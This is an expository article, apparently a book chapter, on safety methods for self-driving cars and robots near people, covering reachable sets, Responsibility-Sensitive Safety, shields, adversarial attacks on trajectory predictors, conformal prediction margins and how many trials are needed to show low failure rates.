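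Even this test needs a continuous record of each person's movement. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassified her, so a monitor that relied on those positions would have had to start over each time.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the error matters. A car that braked whenever it mispredicted a distant vehicle would often stop needlessly, so the regret-based measure counts only errors that lead to a worse action. Guo and Su leave the car's response to an alarm for future work. Sudden braking could surprise the driver behind, so the planner needs a response that is safe even when the alarm is false.

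## Can a planner be safe without trusting its prediction?

A monitor can detect a failing model only after the person has done something unexpected. A planner can avoid relying on the model at all by staying out of the person's reachable set, which is every position they could physically reach by a given time. To compute this set, the planner needs only the person's current position and a limit on how fast they can move.

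A pedestrian who can move at up to 2 meters per second in any direction may be anywhere within 6 meters of their starting point after 3 seconds, a circle of about 113 square meters. The area grows with the square of the time, from about 13 square meters after 1 second to about 314 after 5.

A planner that uses reachable sets accepts a plan only if the car stays outside the set at every moment and ends up stopped. If the planner can't find a new plan that passes this test, the car finishes the last plan that passed, which brings it to a stop. A car that starts out safe will therefore never hit the pedestrian while moving, as long as the pedestrian stays within the assumed speed limit.

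Even this guarantee depends on an assumption about how fast people can move. Two meters per second is a fast walk, and many people can run more than twice as fast. Doubling the limit to 4 meters per second quadruples the area a person could reach in 3 seconds, to about 452 square meters.

### The cost of avoiding the whole set

Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the sidewalk, 2 meters from a car's path. Moving at 2 meters per second, they could be in the path after 1 second. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 meters per second squared can stop within that second only if it is going 3.5 meters per second (about 8 mph) or slower. It would have to slow to that speed for everyone standing near the curb.

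*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes two automated cars approaching a zebra crossing while a pedestrian walks across. The set of positions the pedestrian could reach in the worst case is so large that neither car can proceed. Here, a single pedestrian causes the same freezing problem as a crowd.

A car on a highway may have no action that guarantees its safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others, any of which could swerve into it no matter what it does. A planner that refused to enter such situations would have to stay off the road.

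### Leaving out unlikely or illegal behavior

Planners can make the sets smaller by excluding some physically possible movements, such as those a behavior model rates as very unlikely. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* instead identifies what a pedestrian is currently doing and builds a set from recordings of how other pedestrians moved while doing the same thing. The method assumes that the pedestrian's movement will stay within the range of those recordings.

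Another way to shrink the sets is to assume that people obey traffic law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes all the space another car could occupy, then removes the parts it could reach only by breaking traffic rules. The remaining space includes every legal maneuver, however unusual. But a planner that applied this idea to pedestrians by assuming they cross only at crosswalks would have ignored the path of the woman in Tempe.

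Reachable sets can also cover people the car hasn't detected. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) treats the space behind an obstacle as if it might contain a road user at any position and speed within set limits. At three simulated intersections, the planner avoided every collision and still got through traffic at a reasonable speed. A driver who left the hidden space faster than the assumed limit could still hit the car.

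### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, start from the legal duty to take reasonable care. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines which bad behavior by others a careful driver has to allow for. Its simplest rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car:

gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

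Here v₁ is the following car's speed and v₂ is the lead car's speed. The following car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ (rho), then brakes at b₁ or harder. The lead car is assumed to brake no harder than b₂. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car may need to stop, and the last term is the distance the lead car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

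Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph). The following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at no more than 2 meters per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared or more. It may travel 10.25 meters before braking and another 55.1 meters while braking, for a total of about 65.4 meters. If the lead car may brake at 8 meters per second squared, it could stop within 25 meters, so the gap has to be about 40 meters. If the lead car brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared, it needs at least 50 meters to stop, so a gap of about 15 meters is enough.

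The table also shows how many cars per hour a lane could carry if every car were 5 meters long and kept exactly this gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the lead car | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15 m | 0.8 | 3,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1.6 | 1,900 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| No limit | 65 m | 3.3 | 1,000 |

The assumption about the other driver therefore changes road capacity more than threefold. With no assumed limit on the lead car's braking, the following car has to treat the lead car as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and propose that regulators set the values.

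When the gap becomes too small, the following car must brake at b₁ or harder after its response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that obeys this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

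The proof doesn't cover a lead car that brakes harder than assumed. If the following car keeps the 15-meter gap and the lead car brakes at 8 meters per second squared, a follower that does only the minimum RSS requires will hit it at a relative speed of about 12 meters per second (26 mph). But a follower that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes just as hard as the lead car needs a gap of only 10 meters. Because the 15-meter gap allows for a worse response from the follower, it can still be enough when the lead car brakes somewhat harder than assumed.

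At intersections, RSS checks whether the other driver can still yield, rather than predicting whether they will. A car with the right of way may continue normally as long as the other driver, even if slow to respond, has room to stop before the junction. This assumes that drivers who can stop generally will. If one visibly isn't stopping, RSS requires the car to brake or steer away when it can do so without causing another crash. To choose that maneuver, RSS uses a simple prediction that the other driver will carry on as before.

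RSS requires the car to be able to stay at least 50 centimeters from a pedestrian standing on a residential street, far less than the 6 meters in the reachable-set example. The distance is shorter because RSS assumes that a pedestrian who starts moving will begin to slow down after half a second and stop after one second. For someone running at 10 kilometers per hour, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 meters, although its stated parameters seem to give only about 5.

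Cars may also pass a crossing at normal speed when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, RSS doesn't hold the car responsible. RSS therefore guarantees that the car won't cause a crash by this definition, but the car could still hit someone. A car must still brake for a pedestrian who entered the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian had no right to cross. This rule would probably have required the car in Tempe to brake, provided its software had tracked the woman as someone crossing the road.

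### Shields that rely on an evasive action

RSS needs a definition of acceptable behavior for each kind of road situation. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that requires designers to specify much less: one backup action for the robot, such as gentle braking, and a set of evasive actions for the person, such as braking at or above a certain rate while steering in any direction within a range. The person may otherwise do anything, but the method assumes that they will take one of these evasive actions when they need to and that they allow for the possibility that the robot will take its backup action.

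A shield is a program that checks another controller's actions and overrides unsafe ones. At each step, this shield does the following:

1. It takes the action the controller wants and works out the situation that would follow.
2. From there, it assumes that the robot takes its backup action at every step.
3. It calculates a set that includes every position and speed the person could have after taking any of the evasive actions.
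4. If no combination leads to a collision and both sides end up stopped, it allows the controller's action.
5. Otherwise, the robot takes its backup action.

For example, a driver approaching a junction at 15 meters per second needs 37.5 meters to stop if they brake at 3 meters per second squared. If the shield assumes the driver will brake at least that hard and without delay, it may let a self-driving car pull out when the driver is 40 meters away. A driver who brakes at only 2 meters per second squared would reach the junction at about 8 meters per second.

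Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulated merges, crossings and left turns. They combined it with an aggressive controller that ignored people and drove straight for its goal, and compared it with a planner that tried to avoid people by predicting that they would keep a constant velocity. Over 100 runs with simulated people, the shielded robot had no collisions. It was only slightly slower than the aggressive controller alone, and much faster than the comparison planner, which had some collisions.

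The researchers then had 18 people control the other car with a keyboard and told them to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded robot was again much faster than the comparison planner, but somewhat less safe. This doesn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which applies only to people who meet its assumptions. The researchers had made the shield as aggressive as they could without causing collisions with simulated people, and they say more cautious settings based on data from real drivers could make it safe.

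Designers can also choose a backup action to suit the road. In one test, the researchers prevented the robot from stopping in the middle of an intersection. It took slightly longer to reach its goal but never blocked the intersection.

### A fixed walking speed in factories

Factory robots use a simpler version of the same idea. Under the international specification ISO/TS 15066, a robot can work near people without a fence if it always stops before anyone can reach it. If the system doesn't measure how fast a person is moving, designers must assume that they are approaching at 1.6 meters per second. The required separation is roughly

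person's speed × (robot's reaction time + stopping time) + distance the robot travels before stopping + a margin for reach and measurement error

Suppose a robot arm moving toward a worker at 1 meter per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop. The rule allows for the worker covering 0.8 meters in that time and the arm about 0.3, so the separation has to be 1.1 meters plus the margin. A worker running at 3 meters per second would cover 1.5 meters, 0.7 more than the rule allows for, and could reach the arm before it stopped.

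The robot can follow the rule without predicting where the worker is going, but it also stops for people who are only walking past. These extra stops are easier to accept in a factory, where managers can mark out walkways and train the staff, than on a public street.

### Guarding against a deliberate opponent

People who want a system to fail may look for situations where its model of them is wrong. Researchers have studied this problem in security games, where a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender sets the probability of guarding each target, and an attacker who knows these probabilities chooses where to strike. Airport police and the US Federal Air Marshals have used software based on such games.

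The standard method assumes that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected value. Its main rival, BRQR, assumes that the attacker follows the Boltzmann model. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, developed a third method, MATCH, which limits the damage when the attacker makes a different choice from the one predicted. It starts from the attacker's best target and requires, for every other target that might be unguarded,

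defender's extra loss ≤ k × attacker's loss from choosing that target

Both losses are measured against the outcome when the attacker picks the best target. (Pita and colleagues call k "beta", but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) The defender plans for the worst case when k is zero, and for a perfectly rational attacker when k is so large that the limit has no effect.

Suppose the best target is worth 3 points to the attacker and −1 to the defender, while a second target is worth 2.8 to the attacker. With k set to 1, the second target can be no worse than −1.2 for the defender. A plan that assumes a perfectly rational attacker might leave it at −5, because such an attacker would never choose it, but a real attacker could easily overlook a difference of 0.2.

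Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in an online game with eight gates and three guards. As attackers, 363 people played 8,823 games under 104 different sets of rewards and penalties, and they earned a bonus for successful attacks. In the 100 new settings, which the researchers chose to cover a wide range of cases, MATCH did significantly better in 42, BRQR did significantly better in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference.

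The Boltzmann model's predictions did not fit people's choices in 83 of the 100 settings. The researchers therefore took 15 of the settings where MATCH had won and estimated the rationality coefficient separately for each, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39. Even with these new values, the Boltzmann model did not fit people's choices in any of the 15 settings. MATCH still won in 8 of them, with no significant difference in the other 7, though this comparison favors MATCH because it includes only settings where MATCH had already won.

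A year later, a better model of attackers reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the Boltzmann formula but replaced expected value with a simple score:

score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

In the model, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of meeting a guard deters people as much as losing about 2.7 points of reward. The researchers estimated the model's weights from only 33 people playing 10 games, yet it fitted people's choices in about half of the earlier settings. In 22 new settings, a defender using the model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and worse in 1.

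The researchers also improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's loss with the new score and using the new model to choose k. Against this version, a defender that relied on the model alone won in only 5 settings and lost in 3. Most of the advantage therefore came from a better description of attackers, which a method that limits losses can also use. The model's advantage over the original MATCH was smaller against experts from an Israeli intelligence unit, who played more rationally than the online participants.

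All these methods assume that the defender knows what each target is worth to the attacker. Participants in the experiments saw the rewards and penalties on the screen, but a real defender has to estimate them.

### Misleading a car's predictions

An attacker can also drive in a way that makes a self-driving car mispredict them. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to a car's path that cause the largest prediction errors. The altered path could differ from the original by at most 1 meter, in lanes 3.7 meters wide, and the car's speed and acceleration had to stay within normal limits.

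Across three prediction models and three datasets, the attacks raised the average error by 167%. In 62% of cases, they shifted the prediction by more than half a lane width, enough to suggest that the attacker was changing lanes. On one dataset, changes of at most 20 centimeters still raised the error by 86%. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's model, because about 90% of attacks designed for one model also raised the error of another.

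In one example, the attacker drove alongside a self-driving car and stayed in their own lane, but the car predicted they would cut in, and its planning rules called for braking at 12 meters per second squared. A driver following behind who assumed the car would never brake harder than 8, as in the RSS example, could be too close to stop. The researchers reproduced the attack in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that such attacks could also make a simulated car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

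Zhang and colleagues trained the models on randomly altered paths and smoothed the observed movements. Together, these defenses cut the error under attack by 26% but raised the normal error by 11%. In the braking example, they halved the required braking to 6 meters per second squared. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, got a better trade-off by training on attacks as well as ordinary driving. Predictions improved by 46% under attack and became 3% worse in normal conditions.

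Newer predictors are not reliably harder to fool. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested several on German roundabouts, using an attack method that keeps the attacker's driving plausible (*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, 2025). When the path could change by up to 1 meter, the error of a network called ADAPT rose by 34%, while Wayformer's rose from 1.4 to 10.3 meters and AutoBot's from 1.6 to 14.5 meters. Without an attack, Wayformer had been the most accurate of the three.

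The size of the change hardly mattered for Wayformer and AutoBot, and neither did the network the attack was designed for. Both models may therefore fail on many slightly altered paths, not just carefully chosen ones. If so, someone driving unusually with no intent to attack could cause the same errors.

One possible defense is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of the observed path and averages the resulting predictions. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested it with 20 copies in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. The table gives the average error in meters for one of the better versions in each case, with attacks of up to 1 meter.

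| Predictor and situation | Normal error | Error under attack | Normal error with smoothing | Error under attack with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 6.34 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 2.06 | 0.47 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 2.95 | 1.16 | 1.43 |

Smoothing helped ADAPT without reducing its normal accuracy. It greatly reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack on roundabouts but tripled its normal error, and it hardly helped on left turns. The choice of noise also matters a great deal. One of the other versions raised Trajectron++'s error under attack on roundabouts to 10.1 meters, higher than with no defense.

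In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn that defenses without a proof often fail against more sophisticated attacks. They use randomized smoothing to certify how large a change in a pedestrian's observed path a predictor can withstand. The certificate limits how far an attacker can shift the prediction, but the original prediction may still be wrong.

Designers can also build a planner so that fooling its predictor does less harm. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes maneuvers for an automated car, and a separate program checks them with reachable sets. The system uses the most likely prediction mainly to interact smoothly with other vehicles, relies on the sets for safety, and always keeps a fail-safe plan available. A faked lane change might make the car choose a slower maneuver, but it shouldn't cause a collision as long as the sets include what the attacker does. However,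 SanDRA's sets cover only legal behavior, and an attacker trying to cause a crash may break the law.

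## Can a measured error rate be turned into a guarantee?

A reachable set covers everything a person could physically do, which is usually far more than they will do. Engineers can leave less room around people by measuring how far their past predictions missed. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns those errors into a safety margin with a proven coverage rate, provided that the people the machine meets behave like the people whose recorded behavior was used to measure the errors.

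### From past misses to a margin

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers test it on 99 pedestrians who were not in its training data and measure the distance between each predicted position and the real one. They use the 95th smallest distance as the margin. If that distance is 0.8 meters, the planner avoids a circle with a radius of 0.8 meters around the next pedestrian's predicted position.

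If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 recorded misses and the new one is equally likely, the next pedestrian has at least a 95% chance of being inside the circle. The new miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks by size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the margin.

With n recorded misses and an allowance of α, the margin is the miss with rank

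(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If this rank is greater than n, no recorded miss is large enough and the margin must be infinite. A 5% allowance therefore requires at least 19 recordings for the margin to be finite.

The proof makes no assumption about how the predictor works or what pattern its errors follow. A bad predictor gets the same coverage as a good one, but with a wider margin. This makes the method useful for neural networks, whose own uncertainty estimates can be unreliable.

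The 95% is an average over everyone the machine might meet, so it may not hold for a particular person or kind of situation. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are adults walking steadily and 10% are children who may run. A margin that covers every adult but only half the children still covers 95% of pedestrians. The 95% figure also doesn't limit how far outside the circle the other 5% may be.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of recordings. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that the simple guarantee requires new recordings for each prediction, whereas engineers usually have one set and use it for everything. If that set is unlucky, the margin is too narrow every time. With 99 recordings, there is about a 5% chance that the margin covers less than 91% of people. With 999 recordings, there is about a 5% chance that it covers less than about 94%.

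### Planning with the margin

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds these margins into a planner. A network predicts where each pedestrian will be at every step, and the planner must stay at least a chosen safety distance plus the margin away from each predicted position. It takes the first step of its plan, then replans with new predictions.

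A 95% margin at each step doesn't give 95% coverage of the whole path, because a pedestrian could be outside the margin at any step. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the allowed 5% chance of a miss among the steps. With 20 steps, each gets 0.25%, and the chance of a miss anywhere on the path is at most the sum, 5%.

This makes the circles wider. In a driving test, the researchers divided the allowance by 30, so the margin for each step was the second largest of 1,500 misses. If errors are normally distributed in both directions, this margin is about 46% wider than one that only has to cover a single step 95% of the time. The minimum number of recordings also rises from 19 to 599.

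Dividing the allowance is often more cautious than necessary, because a pedestrian who turns off the predicted path will probably be outside several circles in a row. Engineers can instead record only the largest miss on each path and use the 95th smallest of 99 such values as the margin. This covers the whole path without dividing the allowance. But it gives every step the same margin, which is wider than necessary for the first few steps, where predictions are most accurate.

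Lindemann and colleagues first tested their circular margins on three simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. All three stayed inside the margins throughout in 498 of 500 new scenes, or 99.6%, well above the 95% target. In the driving test, a simulated car had 30 seconds to get through an intersection with four pedestrians. It came within the safety distance of a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs, fewer than the 5 allowed.

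The proof doesn't strictly cover those 100 runs. Each lasted 60 steps, but the researchers had too few recordings to divide the allowance by more than 30. They also used the smallest of the margins calculated for different moments, and let the planner relax the distance rule so it could always find a plan. Approximations like these can matter. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), where a network estimated the margin as the robot moved, the robot fell slightly short of its specified 99% safety rate.

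### When people react to the new plan

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method only on simulated pedestrians, who followed paths generated in advance and so couldn't react to the car. The method's main assumption, that the machine's movements don't change how people move, was therefore true by design.

On a real street, people may react to the car, so the misses recorded around one plan may not be exchangeable with the misses around another. Even adding the margin to an existing planner can cause this feedback problem, because the margin changes how the car drives.

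Binny and Dixit measured the effect with simulated vehicles that steered around one another. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, but all three did in the three-vehicle test. The table shows how often a vehicle's real position fell outside the margin, how many runs ended in a collision, and how many reached the goal safely and on time.

| Method | Two vehicles: outside margin (limit 15%) | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: outside margin (limit 10%) | Collisions | Success |
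|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43% | 57% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Margin calculated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Margin recalculated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Margin recalculated and predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A margin calculated once was much too wide in the two-vehicle test, where it caused deadlocks. In the three-vehicle test it was much too narrow, with four times as many misses as the limit allowed. Engineers therefore can't correct for reactions just by assuming the margin is always wrong in the same direction.

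Binny and Dixit's method recalculates the margin after each round of driving and moves only partway to the new value, so that behavior changes gradually. Its guarantee applies only once the margin and the behavior have stopped changing. In the three-vehicle test, the version without retraining slightly missed its limit, and its margins began to change again when the researchers ran it for longer.

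Even so, the collision rate was only 2.3% with the failed margin, compared with 35.2% without a margin. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) points out that a miss is not always dangerous, since some misses happen because people make way for the robot.

### Adjusting the margin while moving

A planner can also correct its margin during a run, without any earlier recordings. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, change the allowance after every step:

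new allowance = old allowance + γ × (target − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the obstacle was outside the margin and 0 if it was inside, and γ (gamma) sets the speed of adjustment. If the target is 5% and γ is 0.05, one miss lowers the allowance from 5% to 0.25%, which widens the margin to about the largest recent error. Each success then raises the allowance by 0.25 percentage points, so undoing one miss takes 19 successes. A second miss soon afterward pushes the allowance below zero, where the margin would be infinite. Dixit and colleagues cap the margin at the largest error that the obstacle's acceleration allows.

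The method doesn't require exchangeable cases, so its guarantee still holds when people react. With these numbers, average coverage over T steps is at least 95% minus 2/T, or 94% over 200 steps. The proof covers only predictions one step ahead and assumes the planner always finds an acceptable plan.

A limit on the average error rate over time is a weak safety guarantee, because the errors can cluster. At a 5% error rate, predictions could be wrong for 30 seconds of a ten-minute drive, including the moment when someone steps into the road.

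Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a simulated frisbee, with no people involved. With a 5% target, the planner found acceptable plans in 80.9% of 1,000 runs and avoided the frisbee in all of those. Two rival methods found plans in 90.3% and 97.6% of runs, but kept much farther from the frisbee on average. The researchers think their method found plans less often because of sudden changes in margin size. *CoCoNav* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated crowds, where adaptive margins repeatedly rose to infinity after conditions changed.

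### Controlling harm instead of coverage

A wide margin around a distant pedestrian can stop a robot for no good reason. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore leave out the margin and adjust how boldly the planner acts:

new boldness = old boldness + η × (target harm − observed harm)

Harm is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers define, and η (eta) is the speed of adjustment. After t steps, the average harm is at most

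target + (D / η + K) / t

where D is the gap between the starting boldness and a safe level. The extra term shrinks as the run gets longer. The bound holds however people behave, but only if the planner is "eventually safe", meaning that K steps at or below the safe level always bring average harm down to the target. Designers have to establish this for each application. It may be false in a crowd, where people can walk into a robot that is standing still.

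The researchers tested the method on one video of real pedestrians crossing a university campus. They added a simulated robot and aimed for an average distance of at least 2 meters between the robot and the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance to nearest person | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive margin, fastest version | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
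| Controls harm, slow adjustment | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Controls harm, fastest adjustment | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

With fast enough adjustment, controlling harm directly was quicker and safer than the adaptive margin. But every planner in the table met the 2-meter target, including the one that ignored people. A long-run average is only as useful as the measure of harm it is based on, and average distance doesn't reveal the brief moments when a robot hits someone. The adaptive margin may also look worse than it would in reality, because recorded pedestrians can't step around a robot. When the margin grew so large that the robot had to stop, people in the video sometimes walked into it.

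### Limiting how much each update changes behavior

The online methods guarantee averages over time. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead aim for a guarantee that holds each time engineers change the plan. Their method starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and then repeats four steps:

1. The car follows its current plan many times, while engineers record how people move.
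2. They calculate the margin that would cover these recordings.
3. They add the most that people's paths could shift because of the next change of plan.
4. They choose a new plan that is safe with this larger margin.

Write κ (kappa) for a limit on how far people's paths can shift for each meter by which the margin changes. When the measured margin is smaller than the old one, the rule is

new margin = (measured margin + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

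Suppose the old margin is 2 meters, the recordings need only 0.8 meters, and κ is 0.5. The new margin is then 1.2 meters. Cutting the margin by 0.8 meters could shift people's paths by up to 0.4 meters, so the new margin covers that shift plus the 0.8 meters the recordings need. If the next recordings also need 0.8 meters, the margin falls to about 0.93 meters.

In the tests, the formal guarantee was that at least 90% of runs under the new plan would be safe, with 95% confidence that the recordings were not misleading. This is stronger than a guarantee about the long-run average, but it depends on knowing κ, and people may not respond smoothly to changes in the plan. If a car arrives a tenth of a second later, a pedestrian who would have waited may cross instead, so a tiny change in the plan moves the pedestrian by several meters. The formula requires κ to be below 1, which is too small to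 describe such a response.

The researchers tested the method with a simulated pedestrian who moved away from the car, using a predictor that deliberately left out this reaction. Their margins kept coverage at the 90% target. When they recalculated the margin without allowing for the next change of plan, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin settled. Because the pedestrian moved away from the car, low coverage here doesn't mean the car would have hit anyone.

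In a second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others. The margin shrank from 8 meters to about 1, and coverage stayed above 90%. But the simpler methods had no collisions either, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid the one being tested. No real people took part in either test.

Two papers from 2026 extend this approach, but it still requires a limit on people's reactions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* applies it to feedback controllers and assumes a known bound on how much a policy change can increase the misses. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* shows that when retraining has almost settled, the loss of coverage is roughly proportional to the remaining distance from equilibrium and to how strongly behavior responds.

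*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adapts the method to teams of robots. In a simulated formation test, a version that ignored the effect of each update fell below its 90% target, and more of its robots hit obstacles. The robots were reacting to one another, so the test doesn't measure how strongly people react.

### How many trials would a rare failure take?

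The planners in these tests allowed miss rates of roughly 1% to 15%. In the yielding example, going first stopped being worthwhile once the other driver had a 0.01% chance of failing to yield. A 5% limit is 500 times as high. Real collision rates should be well below the miss rate, since many misses are harmless, but the proofs don't establish how far below.

Testing can give a separate limit on the collision rate. If each trial has probability p of a collision, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

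Dixit and colleagues' drone avoided the frisbee in all of the roughly 809 runs where it had an acceptable plan. By the rule of three, the true failure rate in such runs could still be as high as about 0.37%, or 1 in 270. That is 37 times the break-even rate in the yielding example, and it doesn't account for the 191 runs without an acceptable plan. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Showing that a death rate is below one per 80 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, would take about 240 million miles without a death.

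Conformal prediction has the same problem. A margin that is allowed to fail 1 time in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 recordings, and with exactly that many, it equals the largest miss among them. It takes about 30,000 recordings to be 95% confident that the margin from one particular set stays within that failure rate, for the same reason as in the rule of three. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler formula to reach 95% confidence, but it would need about 150 million recordings.

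All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and take place under the same conditions. Thirty thousand encounters at one quiet junction are weak evidence about a busy one. The count must also start again after any planner update that changes how people respond, so a company that releases such an update every month would have only a month to collect the 30,000 encounters.
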